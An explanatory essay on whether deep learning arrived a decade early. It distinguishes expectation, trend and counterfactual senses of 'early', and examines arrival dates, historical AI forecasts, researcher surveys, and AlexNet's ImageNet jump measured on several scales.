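# Did deep learning arrive a decade early? How to judge claims about when AI would otherwise have come

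## What the claim says and what "early" can be measured against

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to learn their own features from data instead of relying on features designed by hand. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the mid-twentieth century, but other methods gave better results for most of that time. Deep learning became the leading method in speech and image recognition between about 2009 and 2012, and most prominent AI systems since then use it. Many people say it came early, often giving a figure of ten years.

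People who say that an AI advance came a decade early do not all mean the same thing. In January 2016 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had beaten the European champion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, commented that the result was at least a decade faster than the trend in computer Go. Ten years later DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program's win over the world champion Lee Sedol came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Yudkowsky was comparing AlphaGo with the past progress of Go programs, and Hassabis was comparing it with people's opinions. Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's researchers for his figure, but they had written only that people thought the feat was at least a decade away, which is an opinion and not a trend.

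### Three meanings of "early"

An event is ahead of expectation if it happens before the date that named people predicted. Checking this requires a recorded prediction of that event, made before it happened. The answer depends on the forecasters as much as on the technology, since almost any event will look early if the forecasters were pessimistic enough.

An event is ahead of trend if it happens before the date predicted by extending past measurements. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of when the event would happen, but someone has to choose what to measure, which part of the record to extend and what to hold constant. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016), Brundage acknowledged that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of trend. He added that the trend was based on the work of small teams with modest hardware, and that it was not obvious whether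 AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for DeepMind's much larger effort.

The remaining meaning is counterfactual advance, the number of years by which an event came earlier than it would have without some named cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this idea in *Superintelligence* to value research. On his account, a discovery is worth as much as having the information sooner is worth. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, finds the idea sound on the whole but raises a puzzle. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of the same statement, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Suppose they worked independently, and that the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had existed (Haggstrom says this number is pure speculation). If only one group had been missing, the proof would still have arrived on the same day, so neither group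 on its own advanced it at all. Yet the two together advanced it by ten years.

Several people sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time, which is called multiple discovery. Because this happens, a counterfactual claim has no definite meaning until someone names the cause. "Deep learning came ten years early" could mean early compared with a world without one research group, without one large set of labelled photographs, or without the video-game industry. There is no reason to expect each comparison to give the same number of years.

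An invented example shows how the same event can be early by one measure and late by another. Suppose a translation program first scores 100 on some test in 2013. In 2000 a panel of experts had predicted that this would happen in 2025, so the program is twelve years ahead of expectation. Scores had risen from 40 in 1990 to 70 in 2000, and at that pace some program would have reached 100 in 2010, so the program is three years behind trend. A rival team would have finished a similar program in 2014, so the winning team brought the event forward by one year. But both teams relied on the same cheap chip, and without it nobody would have succeeded before 2021, so the chip brought the event forward by eight years. All of these statements are true, but someone who hears only "twelve years early" might wrongly conclude that progress had sped up, when it was actually slower after 2000 than before.

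### Neural networks, training and graphics processors

A neural network is a large collection of simple mathematical functions, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, combines the results and passes an output to the next layer. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains this with a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's inputs are the brightness of each pixel, and its outputs are ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

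Training means finding good weights. The weights start out random. The program runs the network on an example, say a picture of a 2, and compares its output with the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would have brought the output closer to the right answer. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that helps, then repeats the process for thousands or even billions of examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, though others had found the basic idea before them.

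So the core of the method was available long before deep learning took over. The main change was in size. Yann LeCun, who built networks that read cheques for American banks in the 1990s, described one in 1998 with seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet, the network that won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012, had eight layers and 60 million weights. Understanding AI finds few other design differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s.

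Larger networks need more arithmetic, and graphics processing units (GPUs) supply it cheaply. An ordinary processor does calculations largely one after another. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video-game scenes, a job that splits into many small calculations, so a GPU has hundreds of small units that work side by side. This suits neural networks because the weighted sums in one layer do not depend on each other, so a chip can compute them at the same time. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, the Google engineer Dean (2022) points out that deep learning consists almost entirely of a few linear algebra operations, such as multiplying matrices. Dean cites a nearly twenty-fold speed-up for a neural network on a GPU in 2004, and speed-ups of up to 72.6 times that Rajat Raina and colleagues reported a few years later. Between those two results, in 2006, the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA,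 a platform that lets programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics.

This arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. They found that it doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards.

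Ten years at the old, slower rate is six doublings, or a factor of 64, while ten years at the new, faster rate is 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million. The rate also affects how many years a jump represents. A system with 64 times the compute the trend predicts is ten years ahead at the old rate but only three years ahead at the new one.

### The ImageNet contest

Many accounts of deep learning's arrival focus on a single competition. ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues labelled by category, with the help of a large online workforce, and published in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest on part of it, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants trained their programs on more than a million photographs with labels from 1,000 categories. They then ran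 the programs on new photographs, whose labels the organisers kept back, and submitted the answers. Under the usual score, a program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error only if the right one was not among them.

Every group in the ImageNet contest had the same training data and faced the same test, so methods could be compared fairly, and the contest became the standard benchmark for object recognition. Support vector machines, an older statistical method, won in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet won in 2012 by about ten percentage points. The organisers retired the classification task in 2017, when, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it had essentially served its purpose.

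### Candidate dates of arrival

The most common date for the arrival of deep learning is 2012. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) counts a "golden decade of AI" from AlexNet to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) also dates the revolution to 2012, while noting that researchers had already run neural networks on GPUs for years. The best evidence for this date is probably the ImageNet contest, where specialists in image recognition switched to deep learning within about two years. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011, one in 2012 (AlexNet), and almost only deep learning entries by 2014.

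In speech recognition the change began earlier. Hinton's group at the University of Toronto trained a speech network on Nvidia chips in 2009, and Hinton was impressed enough to tell a conference of machine-learning researchers to buy them. By 2012 four leading speech laboratories had published a shared view that deep learning would bring major advances, and Sevilla and colleagues place the field's change of mind between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's win. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists a 2011 Microsoft speech system alongside AlexNet as a highlight of those years. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), however, hold in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that deep learning became dominant in computer vision first, and they put speech last in a list of five fields. The two accounts may be based on different tests, since researchers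 can agree that a method will win some years before it has replaced everything else in their systems.

Strong image networks also existed before AlexNet. In 2010 and 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained deep networks on GPUs and clearly improved on the best earlier results in reading handwritten digits. They then beat every entrant using a traditional method in a contest on recognising traffic signs.

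Some authors choose even earlier dates. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) dates the current wave from a 2006 paper in which Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time. Dean dates the resurgence of neural networks from about 2008 and a decade of remarkable progress from about 2011.

Others have a later event in mind. *A brief history of AI* (2021) describes deep networks as coming to the forefront in 2012 but reaching public attention only in 2016, with AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues begin a separate "Large-Scale Era" with AlphaGo in late 2015, when companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend. Leech and colleagues begin theirs in 2016, and their main example of a large-scale system is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February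 2019. People who think of AI mainly as large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will probably date its arrival to 2019 or later.

### The case for 2010, and what the choice changes

Sevilla and colleagues needed a start year for deep learning to fit their trend lines, and they chose 2010 over the more usual 2012. They found earlier examples of each feature that people regard as special about AlexNet. Raina and colleagues had trained a network with 100 million weights by 2009, more than AlexNet had. Cireşan's networks had up to nine hidden layers (layers between input and output), while AlexNet had eight by their count. Researchers had pointed out the value of GPUs for large-scale machine learning as early as 2005. Earlier work had also made large improvements on previous best results. They conclude that by 2010 GPU training of large models was already common, at least a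 few deep networks were highly competitive, and speech researchers were switching to deep learning. They say the choice of year is open to reasonable debate.

This is a good argument that the parts of the method were in place and working by 2010, but a weaker one that deep learning was already the leading method, because nobody had yet entered a deep network in the main image recognition contest. If arrival means becoming the leading method, 2012 seems the better date for images, and some point between 2009 and 2012 for speech.

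Placing the break at 2010 or 2012 makes little difference to the estimated growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues get a compute doubling time of 21.3 months before a 2010 break and 5.6 months after it. With a 2012 break they get 19.6 and 5.7 months, differences well within the margin of error. They find a lasting change in the growth rate but no single jump above the earlier trend. A change in growth rate is hard to pin to a year when the data are scattered, so the compute record cannot settle the date.

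How many years early deep learning was depends a good deal on which arrival date we choose. Suppose someone had forecast, in general terms, that neural networks would take over AI in 2020. The table shows the result for each candidate date under this invented forecast.

| Event taken as the arrival | Date | Years ahead of a 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition begins to change over | 2009 | 11 |
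| Deep image networks trained on GPUs | 2010–2011 | 9–10 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 2016 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 |

The forecast is the same in every row, but deep learning is anywhere from one to eleven years early, depending on which arrival date is used. Even among the dates from 2009 to 2012, the choice changes the answer by up to three years, almost a third of the decade that people usually claim. A vague forecast makes it easy to make this choice without noticing. A precise forecast helps only if it is compared with the event it predicted. For example, a prediction about when a program would beat the world champion at Go can show whether AlphaGo was early, but it is no evidence about AlexNet.

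The arrival date also limits which causes can get the credit, because a cause cannot bring forward something that has already happened. AlexNet's victory in the 2012 contest could have brought deep learning forward by ten years only if deep learning arrived in 2012 or later. If it arrived in 2010, the victory did not advance its arrival, although it may well have sped up what followed. GPUs and CUDA remain possible causes on either date.

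## Recorded forecasts and surveys: what people expected

Nearly all the AI forecasts that researchers have collected from before 2012 are about when machines would match human intelligence in general, not about deep learning. AlexNet could do little more than label photographs, so comparing it with such a forecast takes some guesswork. Deep learning came decades late by the best-known predictions of the 1960s, but at about the right time by predictions extrapolated from the falling price of computing. Most machine-learning researchers of the 2000s seem to have had no date in mind.

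### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tracking down many of the original texts. He found that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He may have meant something less than human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems, or dealing with others face to face. Without that context, the quotation sounds like a forecast of human-level AI by 1980.

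Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that could take over scientific research, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far beyond human intelligence.

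In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. This famous quotation is best left out, because Minsky denied having said it and the article has plain errors elsewhere, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

By Simon's forecast, AI was already more than three decades late when AlexNet appeared, and AlexNet fell far short of what he had described. If Minsky's "generation" means 25 to 30 years, his forecast period ended in the 1990s, at least 15 years before AlexNet.

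Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was less hopeful. His 1963 review of the field covered three approaches to AI, one of which was simulating nerve cells. He thought this approach was important in the long run but did not expect "spectacular results within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in brain science. He pointed out that simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells, compared with his estimate of ten billion in the brain, and that nobody knew how to connect that many. This is a rare early forecast about neural networks in particular, and it held up. Shannon's two decades ended in 1983, three years before backpropagation became popular. But he didn't predict when spectacular results would come, so we can't use his forecast to judge whether 2012 was early.

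Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005, a gap of more than thirty years that covers the period when people would have been forming expectations about the 2010s.

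### Forecasts from the price of computing

Individual forecasts are also scarce for much of that gap. The collection that Muehlhauser examined includes only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the brain's computing power and extended past trends to predict when computers would match it.

Moravec (1998) made the best-known version of this argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions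 per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for the estimate.

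Supercomputers in 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person when a real person would cost far less. He thought AI would have to wait until enough computing power cost about $1,000, which would happen in the 2020s at the pace of the time.

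The date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If $1,000 bought 1,000 MIPS in 1998, a round number used for illustration, reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 17 doublings. Moravec reported that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. These rates give dates of 2032, 2023 and 2015.

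Several others reached similar dates. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also compared computers with the brain, and argued that superhuman AI would come in the first third of the 21st century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who based his forecasts on the growth of computing, predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", that is, pass for a person in conversation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was keeping his estimate for human-level AI, which had a mean of 2028.

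Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* combined the growth of computing with a pattern the neural network researcher saw in its history. He reckoned that major breakthroughs had come at intervals of roughly 200, 100 and 50 years: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable machine in the 1830s, the theory and first working examples of modern computers around 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. Halving the interval again gave 2015 for the next radical change, by which time he expected some computers to match the brain in raw power. If the intervals keep halving, those after 1990 add up to 50 years, so the series converges on 2040. Schmidhuber put the end point between 2030 and 2040. He also asked whether the pattern might only reflect how people remember the past, with more memory given to recent events.

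The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this group's dates were roughly right. He thinks deep learning was easy to predict for the few people who believed neural networks would work with enough computing power, and he finds it surprising that those few were correct. He thinks Moravec was right to assume that nobody would give supercomputers to AI until AI had already succeeded, and that success would come when a student could afford the hardware. AlexNet fits both assumptions, since a university group trained it on GPUs.

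Moravec was right about the direction of change. He observed that the text-reading programs of the late 1980s, which ran on 10-MIPS computers, used hand-designed features. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He expected learning of all kinds to matter more as computers grew faster, which is a fair description of what happened in 2012.

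The dates are less impressive, because none of these people forecast when neural networks would become the leading method. Moravec forecast when hardware could support a humanlike robot. His date is compatible with AlexNet in 2012, but it would also be compatible with deep learning taking over in 2005 or 2019. Schmidhuber's 2015 is closer, but a reader in 2006 couldn't have told from it that the next radical change would be in AI.

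Moravec's dates also moved, as he explained in Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The table follows his account.

| When Moravec made the estimate | Computing needed (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | Not stated | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
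| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec moved his forecast later partly because he raised his estimates of how much computing the brain does, and partly because he gave up hope that anyone would pay for a large project. AI was decades late by his 1974 forecast and on time by his 1998 one, so whether he was right depends on which forecast is meant.

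Another problem with Moravec's forecast of humanlike AI in the 2020s is its assumption that AI has to wait for cheap machines. In a published exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest computer available to any researcher. If the typical machine mattered, he pointed out, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Companies stopped waiting for cheap machines once deep learning had succeeded, and Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, cites an estimate of about $10 million for a single large training experiment in 2018. If humanlike AI does arrive in the 2020s, it will be partly because companies spent far more than Moravec's forecast allowed for.

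### Researchers who gave neural networks no date

Mainstream researchers left almost no forecasts to score. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, write that the machine-learning mainstream largely failed to anticipate the shift to deep learning. They say many researchers knew about deep networks but considered them computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance. They rely on a later review of the field for this, because nobody had surveyed researchers about it before 2012.

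Bao and colleagues' own evidence is about what happened after AlexNet. They followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before it. Those who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adopt the new methods. We would expect this if the change surprised them, but also if they had seen it coming and found it hard to retrain, a difficulty Bao and colleagues discuss at length.

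Even enthusiasts usually didn't give dates. Schmidhuber reported in 2006 that some researchers were talking of a renaissance of recurrent neural networks, which have feedback connections and can process sequences such as speech. These researchers expected more and more applications "soon".

A general reason for this omission is that it is probably easier to forecast what a technology will be able to do than how it will do it, because economic incentives depend mainly on the result (Muehlhauser 2016, a separate study of AI timelines). A researcher in 2005 could have had a view on when programs would recognise objects reliably without having one on whether they would use neural networks.

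No recorded forecast supports the claim that deep learning came ten years before mainstream researchers expected it. If asked in 2005, these researchers might have predicted that it would arrive in 2022, or that it never would.

### What collections of old forecasts can show

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) was the first large attempt to study AI forecasts as a group. It used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 onwards, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range and using his judgement when the wording was vague.

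Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts tend to choose that range. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

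If people do tend to predict that AI is a fixed number of years away, whether it looks early depends on when they were asked. Forecasters who always answer "20 years" will predict 2010 if asked in 1990 and 2030 if asked in 2010. An AI system that appears in 2020 is ten years late by the first forecast and ten years early by the second, even though the forecasters learned nothing in between.

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a related collection and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Speech researchers were already switching to deep learning by then, so those 23 forecasts, more than a third of the total, come too late to show what people had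 expected of the period before AlexNet. Muehlhauser adds that collectors with other contacts, for instance in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

Most early AI papers contain no forecast of the field's progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write one than optimists did. Memory skews the sample further, because the optimists' failed forecasts became famous and make the whole field look more confident than it was. After 2012 the bias may instead favour forecasts that came true, as people remember the few who believed in neural networks and forget others who were just as sure of some method that failed. Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because once something has happened, people tend to feel that those at the time should have seen it coming. *AI prediction case study 1* discusses this bias in connection with early AI.

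### The AI Impacts surveys

Systematic surveys of machine-learning researchers began only after deep learning had become the dominant approach. In 2016 Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 answers, a response rate of 21%. They asked the same questions again in 2022 and received about 740 answers, a response rate of 17%.

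The surveys' main question was when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer hardly changed between the 2016 survey, when it was 2061, and the 2022 survey, when it was about 2060. Little more than a year later, in autumn 2023, a survey of 2,778 researchers from a wider set of publication venues brought the median forward about 13 years, to 2047. In the edition published in September 2026 it was 2042.

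The wording of the question made a larger difference than any of these changes. In 2016 Grace's team also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The team considered this much the same as its other question, but the median answer was 2138, 77 years later than the answer to the other question. In 2023 the two answers were still 69 years apart.

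A third approach is to ask how much of the distance to human-level AI the field has already covered. Bergal describes an informal survey in which Hanson asked people with at least 20 years in their part of AI how much of that distance it had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%. At 5% every 20 years, the full distance would take 400 years, and Bergal puts the range at 300 to 400. Answers to a similar question in the AI Impacts survey, which included people with much less experience, implied only about 36 years overall, but about 140 among those with 20 years or more. She thinks the answers differ partly because progress was slow for much of those two decades and then sped up, so people who look back further see a lower average rate.

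Researchers did better on specific tasks, at least at first. The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median predictions with what had happened. He counted six milestones that came sooner than predicted and six that came later or were overdue. He concluded that the experts had shown no consistent bias.

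The count needs some correction, because the dates in Alexander's own table make seven or eight milestones late, depending on how one treats a half-year difference. Two of the six early milestones, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video, are also doubtful, because he marks them as achieved when he scores the 2016 panel but as not yet achieved when he scores the 2022 panel. Without them, four milestones were early and seven or eight were late. On that count, the 2016 experts were if anything slightly too optimistic, although with so few milestones this could easily be chance.

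The 2022 panel did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had come sooner than these respondents predicted and none later. In eight cases, they had given the milestone less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some of the nine had already happened when they answered the survey.

| Milestone | Date achieved, according to Alexander | Median prediction in 2016 | Median prediction in 2022 |
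|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Poker is the clearest case. A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, the year the 2016 panel expected it. Three years after that win, the 2022 panel's median answer put the same event in 2027, eight years later than it happened.

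Alexander thinks that respondents chose a number of years that sounded suitable for an easy, medium or hard task, without thinking much about the actual date. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, about half of the six years separating them. It would have moved the full six years if respondents had given the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The exceptions were mostly in mathematics. Respondents brought forward their date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, from 2051 to 2027, and their date for AI proving publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037.

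If Alexander is right, the 2016 survey's forecasts were accurate partly by luck. People predicted that AI would be able to do medium-hard tasks in six or seven years, and they happened to be asked six or seven years before language models could do them.

These surveys show that specialists kept misjudging AI after they had seen deep learning succeed. Some advances came sooner than they expected and others later. For example, the 2016 panel expected programs to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but in 2023 none had. The surveys can't show whether deep learning itself arrived early, because the first took place four years after AlexNet, and all but one of the milestones that Alexander counts as achieved date from the 2020s.

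### Two forecasts with exact scores

Benchmark scores and competition medals leave much less room for argument than milestones like "a good school essay". In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%. At the end of that month Google researchers reported that a language model called Minerva had scored about 50%, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025.

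In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The specialists' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal score.

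One result here did come ten years earlier than a recorded forecast, but it came in 2025 and was only five years earlier than the specialists' forecast. Neither contest is evidence of what people expected of the 2010s.

### When a surprise does not mean a break in the trend

Forecasters can be wrong about a steady trend because they never looked at it, or because they didn't trust it to continue. Alexander describes an example from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from thousands of people. Users forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a set of tests that included a university entrance exam and a video game. The forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years.

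In April 2022 the forecast dropped sharply again. Most commenters pointed to PaLM, a language model that Google had just described. PaLM used much the same method as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it performed about as well as earlier work on larger models had led people to expect. One forecaster explained that the result was predictable but still removed some uncertainty. The forecast therefore moved by years on evidence that an existing trend was continuing.

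Forecasters also change their minds for reasons unrelated to recent progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a detailed model in the tradition of Moravec, comparing the cost of training an AI system with what someone might be willing to pay. It gave a median of 2052 for AI that could transform the world. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected. But she had also lowered her threshold for what counted as transformative and corrected an overestimate of what computing cost in 2020, and neither of those changes was a response to AI improving faster than she had expected.

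Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and forecast on Metaculus, observed that people often revise their forecasts when a striking result appears because it prompts them to reconsider the question. They may then be accounting for several years of steady progress at once.

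## Performance records: image recognition and other benchmarks

Test scores provide a baseline that doesn't depend on what anyone expected. For deep learning, the obvious source is the ImageNet contest. By the usual calculation, AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the contest's earlier trend, well short of the decade that people often claim. But only two contests came before AlexNet, and changing one of those earlier results by one percentage point can shift the estimate to anything from under two years to almost twelve.

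### Measuring years ahead of trend

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of machine-learning researchers, also spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how it measured them. A researcher picks a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and collects the record at each date. The researcher then works out the average yearly progress up to the last record before the event, and uses that rate to calculate what value to expect at the date of the event. The size of the jump is:

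years ahead = (observed value − expected value) ÷ past yearly rate

The expected value is the last record plus the gain that the past rate of progress would have produced since then. In AI Impacts' invented example, the last record was set five years ago at 600 units, progress had been two units a year, and a new development reaches 800 units. The expected value is 600 + 2 × 5 = 610. The new record is 190 units above that, which is 95 years of progress at the past rate (190 ÷ 2).

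If a metric normally grows by a steady percentage each year, the researcher applies the formula to its logarithm. AI Impacts assumed that every trend was either a straight line or steady percentage growth unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards percentage growth in doubtful cases. It waited for two fast results in a row before treating a faster pace as the new trend.

AI Impacts reported only jumps of at least ten years, and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Catching up to the earlier trend doesn't count as a jump, so if a metric doesn't improve for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once, the formula gives a jump of zero years.

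### AlexNet on three scales

Russakovsky and colleagues list every team's error rate in the early ImageNet contests. The lowest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012. AlexNet's team also submitted a version with a 15.3% error rate, but it was trained on extra photographs, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare.

The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. At that rate it would have been 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7.0 points lower than that, equal to about 2.9 years of progress at the 2010–2011 rate.

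Raw error percentages are probably the wrong scale for measuring progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, though both are a fall of one point. A straight line through the error rates from the first two contests would also reach zero in late 2021 and go negative after that. AI Impacts thought two other scales more plausible. One is the logarithm of the error, which treats equal proportional reductions as equal progress. The other is the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of photographs a program labels per mistake. That number was 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 for AlexNet.

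| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress in 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Each value in the last column is one less than the value in the column before it because one year passed between the contests. AI Impacts rounds the results to three, four and six years.

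The results before AlexNet don't establish which scale is right, because there are only two, from 2010 and 2011, and a straight line fits any two points exactly on all three scales. The three trends also give nearly the same expected error for 2012 (23.4% on the raw scale, 23.6% on the logarithmic scale and 23.8% on the reciprocal scale). They differ substantially only when extended further, reaching 16.4% in late 2014, early 2016 and late 2017 respectively. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

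The rate is also sensitive to small changes in the results, because it is the small difference between two larger numbers. If the 2011 winner had done one point better or worse, the answers would have been as follows.

| Lowest error in 2011 | Years ahead, raw error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
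| 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

A difference of one point could easily have arisen from changes in the entrants and the test. Eleven teams entered in 2010 but only four in 2011, and the 2010 winner, a group led by the electronics company NEC, was not among them. The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories for 2011, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline in a photograph. Chance differences between test photographs are less of a worry, because Russakovsky and colleagues found the contest results statistically significant.

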